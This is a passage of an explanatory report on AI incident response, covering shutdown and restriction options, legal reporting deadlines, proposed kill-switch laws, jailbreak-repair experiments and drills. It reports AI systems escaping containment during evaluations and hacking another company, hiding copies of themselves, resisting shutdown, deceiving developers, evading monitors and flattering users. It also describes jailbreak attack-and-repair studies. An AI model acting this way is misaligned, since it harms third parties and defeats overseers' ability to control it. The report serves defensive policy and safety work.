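Microsoft acknowledges that this approach has drawbacks. Where logging conflicts with privacy, it expects companies to compromise on both. Responders may also spend days looking at violent or exploitative material, which has measurable psychological effects. Microsoft recommends rotating staff, scheduling breaks and arranging support from colleagues, and accepts that this leaves fewer people working at any one time. Rotation would be very difficult for a company with only two qualified responders.

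Microsoft also concedes that teams with immature incident processes may lack the discipline to keep up a staged response. This is a serious limitation, because those teams probably need a plan most.

### Restrictions short of a shutdown

Responders can act within an hour only if someone has worked out the available actions beforehand. The intermediate steps mentioned earlier come from a longer list that O'Brien and colleagues published in September 2023.

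| What the developer restricts | Examples |
|---|---|
| Users | Block particular people or groups, or admit only an approved list |
| Frequency | Cap the number of prompts, users, applications built on the model, or calls it makes to other software |
| Capabilities and features | Filter outputs, reset long sessions, stop customers from retraining the model, or limit its ability to set itself new tasks |
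| Uses | Ban high-stakes applications, limit access to outside tools, or offer only narrower versions of the model |
| Everything (shutdown) | Withdraw the model, cut power to its servers, destroy it, or forbid its return until an independent review approves |

Developers can combine these measures to suit the threat. A filter is useful when a single output, such as the design of a pathogen, could be disastrous. A cap on frequency is better against disinformation, which does more damage in bulk.

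In one of the paper's fictional scenarios, a company raises its cap on the number of prompts customers can send per hour after a long period of safe use. AI agents that used to stall several minutes into each hour can now run continuously, and they become popular. Journalists then discover that opposition forces are using such agents to destabilise a small country's government. Other agents, whose operators are unknown, are stealing trade secrets about computer chips.

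The company brings back a cap for everyone except customers on a pre-approved list, such as emergency services and energy companies. It contacts safety-critical customers who are not on the list to discuss fallbacks. The company lifts the cap only after identifying the culprits and adding further safeguards, which takes several months.

The company was reversing its own recent change, so it could act before it knew who was responsible. But it had to learn of the misuse from the press.

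Exempting critical customers from a shutdown is unsafe if attackers can break into their accounts. In another scenario by O'Brien and colleagues, attackers use a leaked rival model to get past a company's filters and obtain, among other things, a process for developing airborne rabies. The company considers keeping the service running for approved customers but decides against it, because the attackers could use the leaked model to break into those customers' accounts and continue the attack. Instead, it withdraws the model completely and helps critical customers move to weaker systems or human operators.

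### When a system resists or the harm crosses borders

All the measures on that menu assume the developer still controls the model. Gruetzemacher considers catastrophes in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it would be extremely costly. The framework separates accidents from cases in which a system works against the people trying to stop it.

In an accident, many AI agents might compete for electricity or money faster than anyone can intervene. Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, like those that automatically halt trading on stock exchanges when prices fall too fast, because the trouble should end once the systems can no longer affect one another. A system that resists control can adapt to people's responses, so Gruetzemacher wants officials to follow a planned series of increasingly severe steps. Each step needs approval from a higher level than the last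 and stays in place until somebody has verified that the threat is gone.

The framework sorts incidents into three severity classes:

- Class 0 incidents need only local measures, up to shutting one data centre.
- Class 1 incidents justify wider restrictions on data centres, networks or robots.
- Class 2 incidents justify an emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure such as power, which could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people.

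These classes depend on which restrictions an incident merits. Responders must therefore decide which restrictions to apply before they can assign a class, so the class is little help in making that decision.

Gruetzemacher's distinction between containing a threat and neutralising it is more useful for ordinary plans. A hostile system could hide copies of itself on people's devices and restart if restrictions are lifted too early. Even after an accident, systems should return in a limited "safe mode" until checks are complete.

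The framework relies on analogies with nuclear plants, power grids and financial markets, and it leaves out detection and verification. This is a large omission because a Class 2 shutdown requires near certainty that the threat is real, which Gruetzemacher accepts may not come quickly.

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) covers a different decision, whether an incident needs an international response. Its flowchart has eight criteria and three outcomes: escalate, alert other countries, or discard.

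A user of the guidance first discards cases that AI did not help to cause and those in excluded fields, such as military use. Three kinds of event then require immediate escalation, even if nobody has yet been harmed: AI help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, theft of a model's weights, and a developer's loss of control over a model. In other cases, the user groups incidents that share a cause and rates the severity of their combined harm. The user also checks whether containment requires action by several countries and whether permanent damage in one country would affect others. A near miss can still warrant an alert if it exposed a wider weakness.

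Gomez and colleagues tested the flowchart on ten documented incidents they had chosen themselves. Five led to escalation, two to an alert and three to a discard. The flowchart worked well for sudden, severe events in which AI's role was clear, such as a state-sponsored cyber-espionage campaign. The discarded cases included an alleged plot to use the poison ricin and a failure to pass on a credible warning. "Discard" here means only that no international response is necessary, so a company or national government might still need to respond.

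The flowchart worked poorly for harm that builds up from many small cases. At the peak, the chatbot Grok was generating about 6,700 sexualised or otherwise non-consensual images an hour, none of which would count as a severe incident alone. Gomez and colleagues report that the images passed the severity test, which requires level 4 out of 5, when grouped together. But when they applied the scale's quantified descriptions, the case reached no higher than level 3 in any category, so it should not have passed if those scores are right.

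Some harms have no clear beginning or end. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. Harm on that scale always crosses borders, so a rule based on its presence would either trigger permanently or ignore the problem. The paper proposes setting a normal level and escalating when the rate, severity or distribution changes abnormally, as banks do with fraud losses. A company could do the same internally, because it cannot measure a response time for a harm with no start date.

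### What AI developers promise in writing

The leading developers' frameworks focus on whether a model is safe enough to release and contain much less about what happens if that judgement is wrong.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) describes an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, which covers how staff decide whether an event counts as an incident, rate its severity and notify the right teams. Reports can come from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press. Response teams investigate and, "if necessary", contain the incident, and the company then considers whether the law requires it to notify anyone. A review afterwards is optional. The framework does not specify response times, who can order a shutdown or what would trigger one. The internal plan may well be more specific, but outsiders cannot hold OpenAI to unpublished details.

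OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in a survey that it could quickly roll back a model worldwide or restrict functions such as tool use. It said it had rolled back GPT-4o after an update made the model too flattering.

OpenAI's written policies may change again. In August 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that the company had not said when its largest reinforcement learning run would resume. It was also unclear whether the next Preparedness Framework would make the company's emergency safeguards permanent.

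In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* included a promise to develop "internal safety procedures for incident scenarios". The list of governance measures in the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, has no such item. The policy does let a Responsible Scaling Officer approve decisions about releasing models and interpret the policy. Anthropic says its response to safety incidents is now part of its Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document written to meet legal requirements. Staff can also report harmful uses through an emergency alerting and response system, according to Anthropic (2026).

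Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls for a "response plan" when a model's test results reach an alert threshold, rather than when users are harmed. The company assesses how close the model is to a dangerous level of ability and draws up the plan. If it judges the risk acceptable and the dangerous level still distant, the plan may consist of changing the threshold. The framework mentions escalation procedures but does not describe them. Google DeepMind also "aims" to inform governments if a model poses a serious risk to public safety that the company has not brought under control.

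Z.AI made the most specific promise. It told the Future of Life Institute that it could return a model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours, and that it had tested this in the previous year. It also reported written thresholds for starting an emergency response and a 24-hour protocol for contacting government agencies. These are the company's own answers to a questionnaire. In 12 hours, the image tool in the earlier example could produce another 2,400 pictures. A rollback also would not change the copies of Z.AI's models that people have already downloaded.

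### Fixed rules or judgement

The documents differ most on how much to decide in advance. O'Brien and colleagues want thresholds for action, such as clear evidence that someone has used a model to design a dangerous new pathogen. In their example, even that evidence first leads to an emergency meeting, where the attendees decide to keep the model available only to safety-critical users and move everyone else to an older one.

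They favour automatic action where a delay would be irreversible. For example, a filter should block instructions for a pathogen without waiting for human approval, because the damage may be done once a user has read them. They also want people to be able to act when no threshold has been reached, since nobody can list every way in which a general-purpose model might fail. Microsoft similarly uses decision trees for containment but severity ratings that depend heavily on context.

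Gruetzemacher relies more on automatic action for accidents, but generally rules it out for Class 2 shutdowns, where a false alarm would itself be a catastrophe.

A simple calculation helps to explain why they reach different answers. An automatic stop saves decision time, but it also stops healthy systems when the alarm is false. If people would recognise every false alarm, the automatic stop is better when

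p × h × t > (1 − p) × c

Here p is the share of alarms that are real, h is the harm per minute, t is the number of minutes people would take to decide, and c is the harm done by stopping a healthy system.

For the payment agent, h is 40 wrong payments a minute and t is 15 minutes. Even if only one alarm in ten is real, an automatic stop prevents an average of 60 wrong payments per alarm. The automatic stop is worthwhile if a needless stop does less harm than about 67 wrong payments (60 ÷ 0.9). Briefly delaying some bills probably does less harm than that.

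If the model helps to dispatch ambulances, a needless stop could kill someone, so it may be better to wait for a person to decide. Gruetzemacher considers it essential that a broken circuit breaker should disconnect the system by default. That rule is sensible for the payment agent, but it is safe for the ambulance service only if human dispatchers are ready to take over immediately.

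## Legal deadlines and proposals for compulsory shutdown

Several laws already set deadlines by which an AI company may have to report an incident to the authorities. A separate duty to be able to stop the system is mostly still at the proposal stage, although Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act calls for high-risk AI systems to have a "stop" button or something similar.

### Reporting deadlines

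Four sets of rules matter most to developers in the United States and Europe. California's *SB 53* covers developers of the most powerful models and took effect in 2026 (Governor of California, *Executive Order N-9-26*, 2026). New York's RAISE Act is similar and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Developers of general-purpose models can follow the EU's voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the Act.

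| Rule | Who reports | What counts | To whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Developers of models whose training took more than 10^26 operations | Death or injury from tampering with or theft of a model's weights, or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely | California's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police if the danger is imminent | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
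| RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents, much as in California | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours from determining that an incident has happened |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law | The market surveillance authority where the incident happened | 15 days from awareness; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
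| EU code of practice | Signatories whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk | Similar harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches such as theft of the weights | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm |

The AI Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for Article 73. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main requirements for high-risk systems, many of them until December 2027, so providers need to check which date applies to their product. The code's deadlines bind only the companies that signed it, but since August 2025 the Act itself has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The Act gave the Commission the power to fine these developers from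 August 2026.

How a law defines an incident can matter more than its deadlines. Under SB 53, loss of control over a model counts as an incident only if it kills or injures someone. A model that breaks into another company's computers without hurting anybody may fall outside the law, unless the incident fits another part of the definition. In an order, the governor asked officials to consider adding a range of loss-of-control incidents, including those that large developers had recently disclosed.

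SB 53 also requires only developers to report incidents. A bank that builds a chatbot on someone else's model has no duty to report under the law, even if the bank is the first to see the harm. The law does require the state to set up a way for the public to report incidents, which could help when the developer hasn't noticed one.

### Running both clocks

Reporting deadlines usually run from when the company learns of an incident, so they do not limit how much harm the incident does. SB 53's main deadline is 15 days from discovery. A summary by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) gives it as 15 days "of the incident", which would be much stricter. The governor's order mentions AI agents that worked to hack other companies, in some instances undetected for months, and none of that time would count towards the deadline.

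The hypothetical health assistant described earlier gave three dangerous answers an hour, and its owner noticed after 72 hours. If the owner then had 15 days to report the problem, they could leave the assistant running, file the report on the last day and still meet the deadline. By then the assistant would have given 1,296 dangerous answers, compared with 252 in the original example.

A 48-hour deadline would reduce the idle owner's figure to 360 if the owner switched the assistant off when reporting the incident. It would not reduce the 216 answers given before anyone noticed. A shorter deadline also gives a company more reason to delay admitting that it has an incident, so the plan should have staff record the time of the first credible alert.

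From that moment, the incident commander has to work on containment while someone else, probably a lawyer, checks at the same time which rules apply and prepares a report for the earliest deadline. Article 73 allows a provider to send an incomplete report first and a full one later, so an unfinished investigation doesn't justify missing the deadline.

The two tasks can conflict, though. Under Article 73, providers must tell the authorities before they alter a system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the incident's causes. Switching off a feature or blocking a user leaves the model unchanged, but retraining it alters the evidence. A sensible plan therefore has engineers save a copy of the model and its logs before they repair anything.

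### The House bill

The most detailed proposal for compulsory shutdown is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917). Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced it in the U.S. House on 23 July 2026.

A draft from ten days earlier shows how it would work. The draft covers companies that offer an AI system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. It applies only if the computing power behind the system cost more than $100 million at market prices. The Department of Homeland Security would have to update these definitions every year.

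Each company would need the technical ability to stop its model from producing output, cut off all users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The department would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving the services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. The list closely resembles the one in O'Brien and colleagues, and the draft also borrows their term "deployment corrections".

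Under the draft bill, the secretary of homeland security could order a company to take any proportionate action after a "covered incident", but would first have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) says all three officials could order a shutdown, but the draft gives that power only to the secretary of homeland security. The company would then have to preserve the model's weights and records, warn users and confirm that it had complied, which the government would check. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

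The draft sets no maximum time for carrying out a shutdown order, though it gives companies 15 days to report an incident they know about. Companies must preserve evidence, notify users and confirm compliance "as soon as practicable", with no fixed deadline. The draft doesn't explicitly require them to test their shutdown switches before an emergency, and the government checks only after a company says it has complied, so a faulty switch might not be discovered until it is needed.

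The definition of a covered incident is broad. It includes unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage. It also includes a system hiding its actions from a monitor or interfering with a lawful shutdown, even if nobody is hurt. Another category, "loss of control", covers a system pursuing a goal its developer or operator did not intend, such as by disobeying instructions in a high-stakes setting. The definition lets the government act before a disaster, but it could also cover a hospital's AI assistant that ignores a single instruction.

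The draft excludes events that happen during structured testing, but it is unclear whether the exclusion would cover an attack that starts in a test and ends on another company's computers. In *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act*, MacKenzie links the bill to such an attack, which OpenAI's models carried out on Hugging Face after breaking out of containment during internal evaluations.

The bill was still in committee in mid-September, according to Hall, in *What even is an AI kill switch?*

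### The Senate, California and Britain

A separate bill from Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, would require developers of advanced AI to install an emergency shutoff, according to Mark (2026) in *Senate BLOCKS AI ‘kill switch’ bill*. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) calls it the AI Emergency Button Act. In mid-September Kennedy asked for unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected, which left the bill to the ordinary procedure. Its prospects were already poor; senators had told Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, that none of the AI bills then before them would advance.

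California has gone further but has not passed a shutdown law either. A 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to build shutdown capabilities, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, but Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, describes his order of 18 September 2026 as a revival of the idea. The order gave officials until 16 November to study whether the state could require a shutdown switch for frontier models, with ongoing checks by an independent organisation that it works.

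The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises the resulting recommendations. Companies would need verified procedures for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. According to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), this power would apply when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system itself, and the panel also wants to cut the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours.

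These are still recommendations. Legislators can introduce bills when they return on 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly to put "real shutdown authority into law". Independent testing would take longer to arrange, because the order gives officials until May 2027 just to publish the criteria and procedures for organisations that want to become official verifiers.

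The British government has rejected calls for a kill switch. *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) reports the argument that Britain would remain exposed to superintelligent systems built in the United States.

### The case for compulsion

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, told Hall that cutting off a system locally is probably trivial, but that companies have little incentive to do it because a shutdown disrupts their business and helps their competitors. If he is right, even a company with an effective kill switch may use it too late.

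A fine changes that calculation only if it is large enough. The House draft's maximum fine of $20 million a day exceeds the daily revenue of any company that earns less than $7.3 billion a year from its model. A company that earns more than that could ignore the order and still take in more than it paid in fines, at least until a court intervened.

Supporters also want proof that a switch works. Brad Carson, who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Nextgov that nobody should deploy advanced models "without a reliable off switch". Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* argues that legislators can authorise a shutdown in one sentence, but that it is harder to ensure the procedure has been tested. California's plan for independent checks is stronger on testing than the House draft.

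This depends on the auditors being independent. Rif Saurous, who works for the evaluator METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies that hire them. The California panel suggested that the state consider assigning evaluations to auditors instead.

Lieu argues that the government needs a procedure in place before an emergency. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic, which led to its two most powerful models going offline. The government had concluded that the models' safeguards were too weak to prevent catastrophic cyberattacks. Lieu takes the episode as evidence that Washington lacks adequate powers, because officials had to use a trade rule with no defined thresholds and no options between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. Lieu is right that the lack of intermediate options is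 a problem, but the draft bill only asks the department to consider requiring companies to build them.

### The case against, and some replies

The most immediate danger is a wrongful shutdown, which Gruetzemacher considers a catastrophe in itself if it affects critical infrastructure. The House draft tells officials to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when they write the rules. It also gives the company 48 hours to ask for reconsideration and the department five days to answer, but the order stays in force meanwhile, and if the department doesn't answer, the request counts as refused. A company that used the full 48 hours could wait a week for a decision, which is a long time for a hospital that relies on the system and has no fallback.

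The Washington Examiner opinion piece *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) warns that a kill switch would cause a disaster rather than prevent one. One reason to take this seriously is that attackers could target a switch that can stop a widely used system, and an attacker who gained control of it could cause the same disruption as a mistaken official.

Critics also ask who should decide on a shutdown. Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, told Hall that people would have to judge when a shutdown is justified, perhaps before they had all the facts. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) find it dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would turn off and when it would be justified.

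The House draft answers the first of these questions by naming the secretary of homeland security. Its broad definition of loss of control leaves the third largely to the secretary's judgement. California's panel would let the company act first and have the state step in if the company refused. This should reduce wrongful orders, but waiting for a refusal adds to the decision time. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School argues that companies need to settle their own policies in advance, and that without them they "have no prayer" of making a kill switch work.

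Bolt (2026), in *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI ‘Kill Switch’ Bill*, reports that Paul blocked the Kennedy bill because he thought regulating AI carries risks and legislators need to understand it better first. This objection is stronger against a government power to order shutdowns than against a duty to build and test a switch, because a wrongly ordered shutdown can hurt people the same day, while a company that tests a switch it never needs wastes some money.

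The British argument about rivals abroad depends on where the developers are. According to the governor, California is home to 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies, so a law there would reach many of them. It would not reach Chinese developers in the same way, and neither California nor Britain could recall models that people have already downloaded. Britain cannot switch off a model in an American data centre, but it could require British hospitals and banks to be able to disconnect the AI systems they use. That would contain many ordinary incidents, though it would not stop a superintelligence.

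## Experiments on fast repair and rehearsals of the plan

Shutting down a system affects everyone who relies on it, so a developer who learns of a jailbreak would usually rather repair the safeguard while the service keeps running. Researchers have measured how well such repairs work, but they have much less data on rehearsals of the rest of the plan, such as deciding who orders a shutdown.

### Repairing a filter from one example

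Attackers have publicly broken some of the best defences within hours of their release. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) therefore tested whether a developer could block a whole family of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples.

Their benchmark uses six families of jailbreak and three language models: GPT-4o and two small models with downloadable weights. A separate filter model reads each request before the main model does. Peng and colleagues compared five ways of updating this defence, and the best was to retrain the filter:

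1. The developer collects one successful jailbreak from each family.
2. A language model summarises how the example works, then writes variants of it that ask for other harmful things. It makes 1,000 attempts for each family.
3. The developer retrains the filter on the examples, the variants and ordinary harmless requests.
4. The developer adjusts the filter's cut-off to keep its refusal rate where it was before.

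After one example from each attack family, the attacks' success rate fell by a factor of more than 240 for new attacks of the same kind and more than 15 for altered versions. A simpler method, in which a language model writes text patterns to block, also worked well on attacks of the same kind, but its effectiveness dropped more on altered versions.

When the developer retrained without the variants, attacks succeeded 12% of the time on average across both kinds, compared with about 1.3% when the developer used all 1,000 attempts. If each try were independent, an attacker would need an average of about 77 tries at the lower rate, up from eight at the higher one. The repair is therefore more useful if the developer also blocks accounts that keep failing.

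Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly with the best method. But the requests used for retraining and for measuring refusals came from the same collection of ChatGPT conversations, and Peng and colleagues accept that this may explain part of the result. The increase can be larger in practice. After the US government restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 over a jailbreak in 2026, the company trained a new filter to block the jailbreak. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*, the filter also rejects harmless programming tasks more often.

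The benchmark assumes that the developer can recognise a successful jailbreak after the model has answered. It also fixes the altered attacks in advance, so it doesn't test whether someone could study the repaired filter and find a way around it. Despite the paper's title, it measures how many examples a defence needs rather than how long a repair takes. Peng and colleagues warn that fast repair may be inadequate where a single answer can cause great harm.

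### How long a repair takes

In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how many hours repairs took. They describe a system that Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese company that employs some of them, has used since April 2026 to update its commercial safety filter.

Staff first confirm a new threat and prepare at least 30 examples, which takes about two hours. AI agents then spend five hours writing about 4,000 training samples and three hours checking and selecting them. Retraining the filter takes another six hours. The whole process takes about 16 hours, or 24 if the filter needs a second stage of training. A new version goes live only if it scores at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat and loses no more than five points on any earlier one. The same work took Sangfor's staff 40 to 90 hours by hand.

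In two months the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It referred the other, an attack in a language with little training data, to staff after two failed attempts. For requests about gambling, the repair raised the share of harmful requests the filter caught from 43% to 99%, and also cut the share of harmless requests it wrongly blocked from 18% to 1.5%.

The 16 hours don't include the time before anyone at Sangfor hears of the threat. The company often learns of a new category of harmful content from customers, such as a bank that notices gambling requests getting through. Automatic detection helps only if the requests look unusual. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a filter that updates itself when it receives unfamiliar prompts. In the paper's own tests, the filter reached its best performance after a median of two updates. When Ming and colleagues tried it on six of Sangfor's threats,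 it never reacted to two kinds of misinformation because the requests looked ordinary.

Although sixteen hours is quick for a repair, it is slow for containing harm. The image tool in the earlier example would produce another 3,200 abusive pictures in that time, compared with 50 in the 15 minutes needed to switch it off. Fast repair is better suited to misuse that takes months. The safety case by Clymer and colleagues considers misuse of this kind and assumes that the developer patches its safeguards every 24 hours.

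OpenAI's repair times vary. In July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on a user's behalf, and found two flaws that could have let an attacker take control of that computer. An attack combining these flaws with a trick for hijacking the agent worked about half the time. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company fixed the flaws within one business day. The security firm Aurascape (2025) reported a different flaw in the same product that August. OpenAI confirmed it the same day but took up to two weeks to patch it. Both accounts come from companies that had reason to publicise a quick repair, so slower ones may be missing from the public record.

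### When attackers adapt

A repair that stops the original attack may not stop the next one. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026), AI agents attacked and repaired ordinary software over many rounds. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender changed the code. In one round, a test confirmed that the repair had stopped the original attack, but the attacker read the repaired code and later succeeded again.

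That experiment was a harder test than most attacks on an AI service, because outsiders cannot normally read a company's filter. Its 117 rounds also came from continuing sessions, so they were not independent trials. But adaptation also works against AI safeguards. In *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026), two automated jailbreaking methods that learn from failed attempts defeated both existing defences tested.

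The best public evidence on how long safeguards withstand attack comes from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, states that UK AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested. The report also compares two systems released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes and a publicly known weakness to break the first system's safeguards against biological misuse, while breaking the second's took more than seven hours and a new technique. However, some other recent systems could still be broken with basic, widely available jailbreaks.

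UK AISI needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's safeguards against cyberattacks, The Decoder reports. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version. The two organisations went through several rounds of attack and repair with GPT-5.6, and OpenAI acknowledges that UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round, often within hours. OpenAI worked on fixes for these jailbreaks before launch, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones.

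GPT-5.6 did much better in a cheaper, automated test. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. FAR.AI's software combined known techniques into several hundred thousand prompts and tried them on four models under the same conditions.

| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
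|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | none found; over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none found; over $14,000 |

The two results for GPT-5.6 are compatible because they involve different kinds of attacker. UK AISI's experts could read the reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitor and see at once which attempts it flagged, an advantage that real attackers lack. FAR.AI's figures are for an attacker with little skill, and FAR.AI warns that an expert could probably find many more ways in. A capable criminal probably falls between these two cases.

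Developers can also search for attacks themselves. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. The best one initially succeeded on 10% of cyber tasks, and on none after further repairs. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a similar automated search for ways to hijack its browser agent.

OpenAI reran old jailbreaks on its later model Astra to check that they stayed blocked. In the company's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of jailbreak requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to its announcement *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI also has a round-the-clock rapid-response programme, but the announcement gives no repair times for it.

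A rough calculation shows what repair speed is worth against a persistent attacker. Suppose the attacker starts looking for a new jailbreak only when the old one stops working. Then

share of time with a working jailbreak = (detection + repair) ÷ (detection + repair + search)

If the attacker takes seven hours to find each jailbreak, and the developer notices it immediately but takes 16 hours to repair it, the attacker has a working jailbreak 70% of the time (16 ÷ 23). Cutting the repair to two hours reduces this to 22%. But if the developer takes three days to notice each jailbreak, the figure is 93% with the 16-hour repair and 91% with the two-hour repair. An attacker who keeps spare jailbreaks would have a working one even more of the time.

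Making jailbreaks take longer to find also helps. In its 2025 work with OpenAI on biological misuse, UK AISI found that by the end, developing a universal jailbreak triggered many moderation flags. OpenAI had turned off account bans for the testers, but a real attacker would probably have been banned before finishing.

### Tabletop exercises and live drills

Most publicly known rehearsals for AI incidents are tabletop exercises, in which people talk through an invented emergency, rather than live drills, in which they carry out the response on working systems. The organisers of these tabletop exercises have published little about how well the participants did.

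The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held the federal government's first AI exercise with private companies on 13 June 2024. It lasted four hours and involved more than 50 experts, according to WaterISAC's *AI Preparedness/Resilience* (2024). CyberScoop's *CISA leads first tabletop exercise for AI cybersecurity* reports that 15 companies and several foreign cyber agencies took part.

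Participants in the first exercise practised sharing information about an attack on an AI-enabled system. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) reported that CISA did not disclose the details at the time. The scenario CISA has since published includes attackers who trick an employee into downloading a malicious AI model, according to the legal blog Alston Privacy. A second exercise tested a draft playbook with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* explains that the agency wanted to improve cooperation between organisations. These accounts do not give response times or describe what went wrong.

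Some AI tabletop exercises have a purpose other than rehearsing how to stop an AI system that has gone wrong. In April 2026 the US Army brought 14 senior cybersecurity executives to the Pentagon for a half-day exercise, with companies including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The US Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026) describes the exercise's aim as speeding up the use of AI agents in defence against cyberattacks.

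*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a RAND exercise using a scenario called Robot Insurgency. Participants play members of a US National Security Council committee, discuss options that their staffs present, and recommend a course of action to the president. An exercise like this can expose disagreements about who should act, but it ends with a recommendation, so it cannot show whether anyone could carry out the decision in time.

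*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other firms have been planning privately for a large AI-related disaster, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. The planning it describes is mainly about the political aftermath and educating members of Congress. OpenAI confirmed that its teams work through a range of scenarios, and Anthropic declined to comment. The article reports no measured results, and Z.AI's survey answer about its 12-hour rollback comes closer to a drill result.

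*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses governments partly on whether they have run emergency exercises with AI scenarios since 2024. A government can meet that criterion even if its exercise went badly. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, still lists tested response playbooks among the things the field needs to produce.

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes, but does not carry out, exercises to measure incident response. One team would play an attacker, such as an insider trying to steal from an AI company, and another would defend. Observers would record how long the defenders took to assess the problem, how long the attacker remained in the system and how widely the fix was adopted. If the defenders did not know when the attack would begin, the exercise would also measure detection time, which most drills do not.

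Even a surprise exercise would be easier than a real emergency, because a wrong order wouldn't cut anyone off from a service they depend on. Real incidents provide some evidence. When security monitoring at UK AISI detected unusual data transfers during tests of OpenAI's models, the institute stopped the tests and isolated the machines. According to OpenAI, it contained the activity about an hour after detecting it. But stopping a test is a much easier decision than cutting off a hospital.

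## How a kill switch is built and how it fails

A decision to stop an AI feature has to reach every machine that runs it, usually through a feature flag. The software reads this stored setting before each request and, depending on its value, either calls the model or does something else. Changing the flag takes seconds, but programmers have to build in the check beforehand, because adding it during an incident means writing, testing and releasing new software while the harm continues.

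### From alarm to fallback

A person's report or a monitor's alarm may trigger a shutdown, or a circuit breaker may turn the feature off automatically. After a pause, a typical breaker lets a few requests through as a test and restores the feature if they succeed. That works well for an overloaded server, which often recovers by itself, but it is a bad way to restore a health assistant that gives dangerous answers, because a few test questions could easily miss the fault.

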